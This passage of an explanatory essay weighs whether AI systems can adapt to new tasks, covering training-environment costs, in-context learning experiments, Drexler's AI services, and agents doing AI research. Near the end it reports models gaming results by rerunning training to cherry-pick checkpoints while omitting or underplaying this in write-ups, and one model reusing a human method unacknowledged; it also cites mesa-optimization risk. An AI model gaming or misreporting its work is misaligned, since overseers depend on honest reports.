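The market for training a model for a single firm is fairly consistent with the arithmetic. Kourabi and Patel thought OpenAI's service for this was unstable and too expensive for most customers. Start-ups charged about a fifth as much, but often lost money. Even this custom training typically targeted widely used software such as Salesforce, and OpenAI was courting large firms that could spend millions, unlike a single laboratory with unusual slides. These reports are from January 2026, and prices may have fallen since.

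### Copying, common tools and cheaper environments

Patel anticipated the objection that it is wasteful for every office to teach its own copy of a model the same thing. He agreed that it makes sense to build in fluency with browsers and terminals, and that sharing knowledge between copies will be one of AI's great advantages over people. But he replied that critics underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

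Another answer, suggested by Sutton's interview, is that a system that learns on the job can be copied too. Sutton pointed out that every child has to learn about the world afresh, whereas a digital mind could do it once and pass the result on. If the first office spends $500 teaching its copy the ordering system, the other 1,999 can have the skill for almost nothing, and the $1 million program never pays for itself. So cheap copying favours building skills in advance only when learners can't share what they learn. There might still be good reasons to build in advance. The company can test a skill before anyone relies on it, and the system doesn't have to practise on the nursery owner's tomatoes. Offices may also refuse to share their copies' skills. Sutton himself worries that a mind could be corrupted by absorbing what its copies have learned.

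Patel's own remarks are mixed on how much work a common set of skills can cover. In a passage that a reader quotes on Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicts diminishing returns from sending out AI consultants. The first thousand would each learn a great deal, but the millionth would probably see little that the others had missed. If so, a company could in principle collect most of what there is to learn about consulting in general and build it into its AI, which would still have to learn each client's peculiarities. The reader agreed about consulting, but expected new lessons to run out much more slowly in AI research and physical jobs.

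Another reader thought Patel was blaming models for problems caused by a lack of engineering around them. Claude Code is a harness for programming, meaning software that controls what information the model receives and keeps, and what actions it may take. The reader said that the same model is much less useful for programming in an ordinary chat window, and that models may become more useful in other jobs if somebody puts in similar effort. This is a fair point about occupations with millions of members, where one harness serves everybody, but it applies less to the biologist.

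The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is the cost of each new environment, which better models lower. In programming, models already write the installation instructions and plant the bugs. If the cost falls from $1 million to $10,000, building an environment is cheaper than learning on the job for more than 20 workplaces, and at $500 it breaks even at one. But the threshold falls only if building gets cheaper faster than learning on the job does. If both become ten times cheaper, it stays at 2,000 workplaces.

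Someone also has to supply the right answers. An environment for the macrophage slides can't score a model until the biologist has said which dots are macrophages. Labeling 200 of them at ten seconds each would take her about half an hour, so building the environment in advance looks practical for Patel's own example. It looks much less practical for a task like choosing which customers to extend credit to, where the right answer may not be known for a year. If a model could build the environment itself, train in it and return to work with no developer involved, the system as a whole would be adapting. Patel would then be wrong about environments but right about the need for learning. Some of his readers expect instead that training in enough environments will teach a model how to learn.

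### What Patel has changed his mind about

In December 2025 Patel expected human-level AI in "the next decade or two". He thought companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He also considered a way out of his dilemma, which was that all this training might only need to produce an automated AI researcher that could then work out how to make machines learn properly. But he found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people had failed to solve for most of a century.

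By June 2026 he was less sure what learning on the job requires. In another essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, he noted that employees often take six months to become productive, and asked whether a model could learn a job by keeping a record of those six months in its input, without any change to its weights.

Patel made the larger revision in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He now expects superintelligence by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. His reason is automated AI research, the route he had dismissed eleven months earlier. He has therefore dropped half of the dilemma, the claim that human-level AI must be far off if models can't learn on the job. He now thinks such models might soon invent one that can.

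He still holds the other half of his view. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), published eleven days later, he says that models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, and he calls it "totally wrong" to think that GPT-6 could automate all office work. He describes GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems in mathematics but can't work as his video editor.

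## The view that enough breadth brings adaptation

In Patel's dilemma, each training environment adds just one more skill. Optimists think that adding enough of them could eventually produce a system that can learn new skills itself. A network trained on ten jobs can do well by storing what to do in each. Every further job takes more storage, whereas a general way of working out unfamiliar jobs takes about the same amount however many there are. Past some variety of tasks, then, training would tend to produce the general method because it needs less storage. If so, a broad system that cannot adapt would be only a temporary stage, because a company that kept adding jobs to one network would end up with a system that could learn new ones.

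*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that this depends on the kind of variety the company adds. Adding environments with different rules trains a model to adapt, because it repeatedly has to work out how a new environment operates, while adding tasks inside one environment generally doesn't.

### Learning from the prompt

The best evidence for this view is in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. For example, given three invented words with their invented plurals, a model can form the plural of a fourth invented word by following the same pattern.

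A network can learn while its weights stay the same. Similarly, a spreadsheet formula that fits a line through data never changes, yet it produces a different line for each set of data. A network's weights could contain a procedure of this kind. In language models, the ability appeared when developers trained them to predict the next token in large amounts of text, without anyone programming it in.

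The model might be working out a new task or, as Chollet suspected of Gemini's translations, retrieving a familiar one. It is very hard to tell which when the training data is internet text.

### The regression experiment

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, got around this by making up the tasks themselves, so they knew every one. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, *w*. The model sees another list of eight random numbers, *x*, and has to predict a target, *y*. To get *y*, the researchers multiply each number in *x* by the matching number in *w*, add up the products, and add random noise. A prompt contains up to 16 of these examples, all from the same task, so a model can make good predictions only if it infers something about *w*.

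The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks at random. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only on fresh examples from those tasks, and then tested it on tasks it had never seen. They repeated this with different numbers of training tasks.

The setting is simple enough that one can calculate the best possible predictor. If the training tasks are the only ones that exist, the best estimate of *w* is a weighted average of them:

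estimate of *w* = Σ *pᵢwᵢ*, with *pᵢ* proportional to exp(−*Eᵢ* ÷ 2*σ*²)

Here *wᵢ* is the *i*-th training task, *Eᵢ* is the sum of the squared errors it would make on the examples so far, and *σ*² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. The weights *pᵢ* add up to 1. A training task gets a large weight if it fits the examples well and almost none if it fits badly. This method is called the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator.

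If *w* could be any list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression:

estimate of *w* = (*XᵀX* + *σ*²*I*)⁻¹*Xᵀy*

*X* is a table of the example inputs, *y* now stands for the whole list of their targets, and *I* is the identity matrix. This is ordinary line-fitting with a slight pull towards zero, which prevents a few noisy examples from producing a wild estimate. The training tasks don't appear in the formula.

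A version with one number per task shows the difference. Suppose each task is the litres of water a greenhouse needs per hour of sunshine, and training covered two greenhouses, which needed 0.5 and 1. A new greenhouse needs 2. After one example (one hour of sun, two litres of water), the averaging method puts 92% of its weight on the greenhouse that needed 1 and estimates 0.96. After ten examples it estimates 1.00, and more examples cannot raise the estimate above 1. Ridge regression estimates 1.6 after one example and 1.95 after ten.

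With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the averaging method, doing very well on old tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by giving the model more examples of each task while keeping the number of tasks fixed. Below the threshold, the extra examples pushed the model towards averaging and made it worse at new tasks, while above it they pushed the model towards ridge regression and made it better. The threshold lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks, or roughly 16,000 to 33,000.

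The first half of that finding suggests that collecting more data on the same few tasks is unlikely to produce adaptation. The second half is surprising because, even above the threshold, the averaging method would have scored better in training. The network could solve new tasks because it did not find the best solution to the problem it was training on.

When the researchers made the tasks harder by doubling the length of the lists, from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold only roughly doubled each time, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the length. That is encouraging for the optimists, since it means that the training tasks don't have to cover the whole space.

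The effect of network size is less encouraging. A smaller transformer switched approach at only about 2,000 to 4,000 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised that threshold, apparently because a larger network can memorise more tasks before it switches. But widening the larger transformer made no difference, so it is hard to predict how a language model many thousands of times bigger would behave. There is also no good way to count the tasks in a body of text.

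### What later experiments added

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports the same shift from memorising to generalising in regression, in a classification task, and in a task where the model estimates the mix of balls in an urn. It also confirms that the ability to generalise can be temporary, since models trained on a moderate number of tasks became good at new tasks early in training and then lost this ability as training continued.

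They explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorising fits the training data better but is more complex, and training favours simple solutions at first. Given enough data, the better fit outweighs the complexity and the model switches to memorising. The time this takes grows faster than the number of tasks. The optimists' argument about costs therefore holds only for a limited amount of training, since a company could get adaptation from breadth and then lose it by training further.

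Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied how the two solutions work inside small transformers. Their tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The general solution finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and counts which symbols came next. The memorising solution uses the whole sequence to identify which training chain produced it, then retrieves that chain's statistics.

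Both solutions develop during training, and the number of chains determines which one lasts. With few chains, the memorising circuit forms first. With more, the general circuit forms first but is later replaced by the memorising one. With more still, the general circuit seems to last indefinitely, and Gibson and colleagues suggest that this is because the network cannot store that many chains. If they are right, lasting adaptation requires more variety than the network can memorise. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (November 2026) finds the same broad pattern mathematically, with the error on new tasks rising during training when there are few training tasks and falling steadily when there are many.

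All the new tasks in the regression experiment came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested models trained on only one region of the task space. They treated each task as a direction in ten dimensions and trained models on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, so an angle of 180° would cover the whole space. When the angle was below about 120°, models handled new tasks inside the region but did badly outside it. Above that, they did about equally well everywhere. With noisy data, the threshold was about 135°.

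So a large number of similar tasks isn't enough. A network trained on a million kinds of driving might handle the next kind of driving and still be useless in a greenhouse. The 120° region also covers more of the space than its angle suggests. In ten dimensions, it contains about 94% of all directions, so the models generalized to the whole space only when training left out very little of it. Still, the farthest test tasks were a long way from anything in training, at about 55°.

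### Why variety might favour search

Before any of these experiments, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave a more general argument about when training would produce a network that searches rather than one that just produces stored responses. A network that searches compares possible actions or plans and picks whichever scores best by some internal standard.

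Noughts and crosses doesn't require search, because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play, but a long maze might require it. A network trained on one such maze could memorise every turn, though a general path-finding procedure is shorter to write down. If training favours short solutions, it might find that procedure, and the network could then solve other mazes too.

They also offer a formula. Suppose that training can apply *P* bits of optimization, where each bit halves the number of options left, and that there are *N* situations, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Building a search procedure that contributes *x* bits whenever it runs costs *f*(*x*) bits of the training budget. Each situation then gets:

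(*P* − *f*(*x*)) ÷ *N* + *x*

The first part is the stored behaviour, which training has to spread over all the situations, and the second is the search, which can be applied entirely to the situation at hand. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training arrives at the value of *x* that maximizes the total.

As an invented example, suppose a system has 1,000 bits of capacity, and a search procedure that uses 500 of them is worth 10 bits in every situation. With 10 situations, storing everything gives each one 100 bits, while building the search gives each one 60 (50 from the remaining storage plus 10 from the search). With 1,000 situations, storing everything gives each one 1 bit, while building the search gives each one 10.5. The two methods are equal at 50 situations; storage is better below that number and search is better above it.

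Its inventors call this a toy model. It assumes that nothing stored for one situation helps with another, which makes storage look worse than it is. Training changes a network in small steps, so it might never produce a search procedure if a partial one is useless. Penalties on running time also favour stored responses.

Search also falls short of adaptation. A chess program can search for a good move in a new position and still be unable to play draughts. To take over the greenhouse, a system would have to learn what its actions do there as well as choose among them. The argument therefore makes it plausible that variety pushes training away from stored responses, but it doesn't establish whether the trained system can learn.

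Hubinger and colleagues raised all this as a warning, because a network that searches might pursue a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. One precaution they mention is building many separate AI services with restricted tasks, which would make sense only if narrow training tends to keep systems from developing search.

### Gato and AdA

Two DeepMind systems, built less than a year apart, show how much the type of training matters. Gato trained on hundreds of tasks but struggled with an Atari game it had not seen. Its successor followed largely the same procedure. *RoboCat* (2023) reports that the team trained the successor on 240 robot tasks, and that it needed 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for each real-world task added by fine-tuning.

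*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the other system, AdA (Adaptive Agent). AdA trained in XLand 2.0, a simulator that automatically generates three-dimensional worlds and games. Some tasks require experimentation, and others require using tools or dividing the work with another player. AdA could attempt each task over several trials. The world reset after each trial, but AdA kept its memory, so whatever it found out in the first trial could help it in the second. As the title indicates, AdA adapted to new tasks in this space on a human timescale.

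Gato and AdA differed in more than the number of tasks they trained on. The recordings that Gato imitated mostly showed competent play, and very little of anyone working out how to do a task. AdA was rewarded for reaching goals in unfamiliar worlds, where finding things out helped it succeed. This suggests that breadth brings adaptation when the training rewards adapting, and that imitating competent play on many tasks may not be enough.

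The comparison is imperfect because the two systems differed in many other ways, including the short input window that may have limited Gato. AdA's new tasks also came from the same developer-designed generator as its old ones. Its adaptation is at most broad generalization on Chollet's scale, and neither AdA nor Gato could have run a greenhouse.

### Transfer between training domains

The environments that AI companies buy mostly train a model to do particular kinds of work well. If the optimists are right, reinforcement learning on some kinds of work should also make the model better at kinds the developers left out.

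Early results were discouraging for this view. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains they had trained in and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Results varied widely between models. One gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 outside it, while a larger model from the same family gained about 25 in its own domain and 24 outside. So the researchers also trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems. Training on mathematics helped with programming, and training on general knowledge helped with mathematics. Neither mathematics nor programming helped with law, finance or medicine.

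*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that training models to act in simulated environments brought small gains in environments they hadn't trained in. A model with seven billion weights went from 27% to 92% in a household simulator after training there, but the average gain in other environments for a model of this size was 3.4 points.

Two of their cases show why the average is so low. Training on questions that require a search engine raised the model's score at online shopping from 29% to 47%, because it had learned to write better searches. But training in a simple grid world lowered the shopping score to 10%. The grid world listed the available actions at every step, and the model had come to depend on the list. In both cases the model carried over a habit, which helped or hurt depending on whether it suited the new environment.

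In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 122 billion weights on 363 long office tasks in 27 categories, none of which involved software engineering. Its score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on a test of repairing real software, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on command-line work. The model also became more careful, running formal tests in 73% of its attempts at the software repairs, up from 38%, although the scoring had never specifically rewarded testing.

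Checking one's work is useful in almost any job, so this is some evidence for the optimists. But it comes from a single training run in which the model first learned to imitate a stronger one, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole result. The researchers also work for Surge, which sells training data of this kind.

Most other studies from 2026 also find some transfer, and it is often lopsided. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which calculates guaranteed minimum accuracies, models trained in one of four domains and tested in another beat the original model in nine of twelve pairings. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that 20,000 artificial programming problems of four kinds improved mathematics scores more than 25,000 real contest problems did, which suggests that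 the variety of the artificial problems mattered.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics did. Because chat prompts are a poor way to teach mathematics, the training more likely brought out abilities the model already had. Some apparent transfer to new domains may therefore be better use of existing knowledge.

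### Sudoku with unfamiliar rules

Nobody can be sure what the models in these studies had learned beforehand. In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) had full control over this because they trained their model from scratch on their own puzzles. Each puzzle is a six-by-six grid in which every row and column contains the numbers 1 to 6. Each world adds two to four rules from a pool of 49. A rule might require every number in row 6 to be three higher than the number in the same column of row 1, wrapping around from 6 to 1.

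The model received the rules either as a short symbolic description or as two solved puzzles. A third version received only the unsolved puzzle, and its score serves as a baseline. The October study then tested puzzles that were new in different ways.

| What is new in the test | No information | Description | Two solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the puzzle | 60.5% | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| The combination of rules | 65.4% | 98.5% | 95.4% |
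| A pair of rules never seen together | 63.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% |
| A rule whose parts had appeared together | 56.7% | 79.0% | 90.8% |
| A rule whose parts had not all appeared together | 52.1% | 34.6% | 65.0% |

A rule has parts, such as its type, whether it applies to rows or columns, and the size of the shift. In the last two rows of the table, the test rule was always new as a whole, but the rows differ in whether each pair of its parts had appeared together in some training rule.

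The model handled a new rule well if it had seen the parts together, and much less well if it had only seen them separately. In the hardest case, it did worse with an accurate description than with no information. Gangloff and Hůla think this is because the model had always received a correct description in training and so had never had to work out the rules from the grid. When they removed the description from half the training examples, the score in the hardest case rose from 34.6% to 58.8%.

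These results give each side some support. Given two solved puzzles, the model beat the version given no information by 13 points even in the hardest case, so it was learning something from the examples. But most of the improvement between the last two rows came from the researchers covering the right pairs in the training set. The model also has only about a million weights, so its results may not apply well to language models.

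### The method and the tasks

Developers train language models with the same basic method they use for narrow systems. They collect a large dataset and correct the model's weights step by step, a process called gradient descent. Both a program that sorts cats from dogs and a model that can pick up a new task from its prompt learn this way. It is therefore hard to argue that gradient descent on large datasets can only produce narrow systems.

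The regression experiment by Raventós and colleagues shows this most clearly. They kept the network and training procedure the same and changed only the training tasks. After training on 32 tasks, the network could not solve new ones, but after training on 32,768, it could.

The tasks can only be part of the explanation, though. A classifier that takes in one picture at a time can't also take in examples of a new task, so it couldn't learn in context however many tasks it trained on. The network has to be able to take in examples or remember what happened earlier, and the training has to reward it for using that information.

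The joined product consists of three networks, each trained on a single job. Adding a fourth network for greenhouses won't make the other three any better at learning. The optimists' argument applies to a single network trained on all these jobs and a great many others, not to a collection like this. So even if the optimists are right about breadth, using a narrow method repeatedly and joining the results could produce a broad system that cannot adapt.

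### Coverage or adaptation

Sceptics can accept most of this evidence and still argue that breadth has improved coverage rather than adaptation. The more tasks a system is trained on, the more likely a new task is to resemble one of them. The system could therefore handle more new tasks from the start without getting any better at learning them.

The results of *Agent-World* (2026), for example, fit either account. As the researchers increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978, the average score across four test domains rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with most of the gain coming from the first 500 environments. They say the added environments improved the model's "coverage of critical interaction patterns". We would expect diminishing returns if later environments mostly repeated earlier ones, but they would also be unsurprising if the model were learning to learn.

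*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped models more in a simulated science laboratory than training in a realistic household simulator did. This counts against the simplest idea of coverage, that training helps most with tasks that look like the training tasks. The researchers conclude that surface resemblance matters less than how much information an environment contains and how much planning it requires. But planning may just be another skill that training had covered.

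The way to separate the two accounts is to measure whether models trained in more environments improve faster on a new task. Suppose one model has trained in 100 environments and another in 2,000, and both, with their weights frozen, spend ten days running a greenhouse. The first keeps 20% of the tomatoes alive on the first day and 25% on the tenth. If the second goes from 40% to 45%, its wider training has given it a better start, which is coverage. If it goes from 20% to 60%, its wider training has made it a better learner.

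Both models in the experiment should get the same amount of training, because the regression results show that more data and more variety can have opposite effects. Outsiders should invent the test tasks after training has finished, as in Chollet's video game test. As in the Sudoku study, these tasks should range from very similar to the training tasks to very different from them, because a model might learn quickly only on tasks similar to those it trained on. The researchers should also repeat the test later in training, in case the ability fades.

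The small regression and Markov chain experiments come close to this, and they support the view that breadth brings adaptation, at least where the training tasks are varied enough and too numerous to memorise. For large models, the evidence is split across separate sources. Agent-World varied the number of environments but measured overall scores, while ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model handles unfamiliar games but can't vary what the model trained on.

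## The view that specialists and their developers are enough

A fourth camp thinks that broad competence comes from having many specialists, and that adaptation comes from whatever process builds the next one. The optimists and their critics both ask whether a single network can learn a new task, but this camp thinks it doesn't have to. After a year, the nursery owner did get a product that ran her greenhouse well. The product had learned nothing in use, but the company had turned her complaint into a new skill. If the company and its product count as one system, that system adapted, though slowly and with a lot of human work.

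Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this view at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he calls the result comprehensive AI services.

### From a need to a service

A service is an AI system that performs a task for a client. Sotala (2020) adds that it delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. These limits apply to the task, so the system can still know a great deal. A translation service turns one text into another and then stops, but it might need to know history, chemistry and engineering to translate very well.

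According to Sotala, researchers make a service by considering a problem, defining a search space (the set of possible solutions), formulating an objective and applying an optimization technique. For the greenhouse, the search space might be every possible setting of the weights in a network that reads thermometers and opens vents. The objective might be the value of the ripe tomatoes minus the cost of heating, and the technique might be reinforcement learning in a simulated greenhouse.

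Drexler argues that AI will come to do this work too. He assumes that advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including the parts of AI research and development that people still do. The conclusion follows from this assumption, but anyone who doubts that AI can do research will reject the assumption. Drexler also points out that partial automation would be valuable. Researchers in 2017 were already using programs to search for better network designs, and faster testing helps people try out their ideas even if programs can't generate new ones.

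Once AI does the development, several services might handle the nursery owner's request. One works out what she wants and asks how many tomatoes she would give up to save on heating. Another suggests a design, perhaps an existing image model to inspect the leaves and a new controller for the vents. Others build the controller, look for faults in it and test it before release. A monitoring service then collects results from every greenhouse with the controller, including hers, and the development services use these results to make the next version.

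This works even if nobody foresees greenhouses, as long as one of the services develops new services. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote that "the 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI", where CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services and AGI for artificial general intelligence.

He thinks this idea seems odd because learning and competence go together in people. We call children intelligent for learning quickly and experts intelligent for performing well. But an expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories might still solve hard problems brilliantly, and we would still call her intelligent. AI developers routinely separate learning from competence, since the algorithm that trains a network is usually not part of the network they ship.

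Drexler sees practical advantages in keeping specialists separate from their developers. A translation system doesn't need to carry the machinery for developing translation systems. Developers can use far more computing for training than any single job would justify, and pool the experience of thousands of copies. They can also test a stable product before anyone relies on it. Safety is a large part of his motive, because he wants the benefits of general AI without an agent that keeps rewriting itself.

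### A workshop that adapts although its models don't

Suppose an automated workshop consists of ten models with frozen weights, each responsible for one stage of development. When the nursery owner's request arrives, the ten models write a training program, run it and test the result, which is an eleventh model that can run a greenhouse. The original ten haven't changed, but the workshop has gained a lasting ability through a new file of weights and a new entry in its list of services. In the same way, a law firm can start taking tax cases by hiring a tax lawyer, even if its other lawyers never learn tax law.

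The company's greenhouse update didn't count as adaptation by the product, because engineers had prepared the product for the task. When the workshop does the same job, it does count, because the developers are part of the system. The developer-aware standard still applies, but the task now has to be new to the whole workshop, including anyone who works there. If an engineer quietly chose the objective for the vent controller, she deserves some of the credit for the adaptation.

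The frozen models still need some flexibility, however. They have never built this controller before, so they have to use in-context learning to work out what it needs from the owner's request and their test results. If they could only repeat development projects from their training, the workshop would fail at unusual requests. The view therefore moves the need for flexibility from the product to the models that build it.

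Drexler wrote in 2019 that defining new search spaces, constructing tasks and inventing fundamentally new methods would depend on human insight "for some time to come".

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Four researchers, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, defended specialists on other grounds in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026). They argue that no intelligence is general, including ours, and that the field should stop aiming for generality.

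People who call human intelligence general may mean that an ordinary adult can do many things, such as planning, walking and recognising objects, or that people can specialise in anything, whether medicine or plumbing. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that both claims are circular, because anyone who defines generality by what humans can do will find that humans have it. Evolution shaped us for the tasks that mattered to our survival. This is why we find walking easy and chess hard, although engineers struggle to build machines that walk and computers play chess very well.

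Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest chess player of all time. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better.

The example is awkward for anyone who counts developers and their products as one system. People wrote the chess programs that beat Carlsen, so if a workshop gets credit for the abilities of the specialists it builds, humanity should get credit for the abilities of its chess programs. People would then count as extremely good at chess.

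Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with this objection. Hassabis says the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In his view, the brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

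The number of possible problems is enormous. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of answers to 30 yes-or-no questions has to cover about a billion combinations, so writing down an arbitrary rule takes about a billion bits, which is more than anyone could memorise. But nearly all of these rules are random tables that nobody would ever want to use. The reply shows that people can't learn everything within realistic limits, but not that they are specialised in the ordinary sense, in which a surgeon is more specialised than a family doctor.

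Goldfeder and colleagues also object to existing definitions of artificial general intelligence. They want a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which Goldfeder's group considers infeasible because it covers every computable environment. The group calls it inconsistent to define general intelligence as matching an educated adult, since they don't think adults are general. They make the same criticism of Chollet, who says that human intelligence is general "in a limited sense". They say OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, isn't possible to assess because testers would need an ever-growing list of jobs.

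The complaint about consistency is largely about the word "general". The complaint about assessment matters more here because it also applies to the joined product. The company could keep adding and testing jobs without ever finding out how well the product would perform on the next job.

Their alternative, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills, so they reject generality but not adaptation. The joined product is a collection of specialists, as they recommend, but it would score very badly on their measure because it spent a year on the greenhouse.

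Speed is much easier to measure than the ratio in Chollet's formula, but it doesn't account for what the system already knew. If the company had already spent a year working on cucumbers, it might deliver a tomato controller in a week and look like a fast learner. The comparison also depends on whether we measure time, data or money. An automated workshop might need three days, a million sensor readings and $50,000 of computing, while a trainee gardener needs three months and a wage.

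Their case for specialists rests mainly on limited resources. A system that spreads its capacity over many tasks has less for each, and training on one task can damage performance at another. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a specialist that made dramatic gains. They grant that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, as when training on office work made a model better at repairing software. They also count a large model as specialised if it sends different inputs to different subsets of its weights. This makes their case hard to refute, because if a general-purpose model matched every specialist, they could say it had specialists inside it.

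Drexler puts adaptation in the development process, while Goldfeder and colleagues want the AI system itself to learn faster. They suggest training it on unlabeled data and giving it a world model, an internal model it can use to predict the results of its actions. Both approaches could use specialists, but only Drexler's depends on AI being able to do a developer's job.

### How much of the developers' work AI can do

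In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI examined tasks that its researchers had handed to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a code editor. It estimated how long a person would need for each task and how often the agents finished without human help. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

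The agents' success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could greatly affect the overall success rate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If researchers first delegate only coding, then make monitoring 39% of the total, the overall rate rises from 25% to 46% without the agents improving. Better models probably explain much of the real rise, but these figures can't show how much. They also cover only tasks that a researcher chose to hand over, and a fully automated workshop would have to handle the others too.

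A 46% success rate is useful to a researcher who can spot the failures and redo them. It would be much less useful in a workshop without people. If each new service required five such tasks in a row, and every task had to succeed the first time, the workshop would finish about 2% of its projects. Agents can retry a failed task, but only if something reliably detects the failure.

Researchers at OpenAI value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), the researchers interviewed still criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights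 for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If they are right, AI has begun to contribute to the part of the work that Drexler reserved for human insight.

The Rundown AI also reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. However, METR had no controlled experiment to separate this help from other causes, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

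METR has since studied a smaller question in a pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 to help them make a fine-tuning script run faster, and had eight hours to do it. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight. This is good evidence that newer models save developers time, but people directed the work in both groups.

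Two other experiments took people out of the process. In one, the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and a strong existing method to beat (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had no internet access and had never seen the human method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

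On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and part of the gain came from outside the scope of the task. After correcting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the good ones. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method is useless. Fable 5 described the repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them in its write-up at all. This is a serious problem for an automated workshop, because the services that test a product depend on honest reports from the services that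 build it.

Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage, because human researchers also have many ideas that fail but tend to publish the ones that work. It also covered only one method, so it can't show how often models would succeed on other research problems.

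In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and those researchers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the graders firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have favoured their own approaches, although they were unusually well placed to judge the answers.

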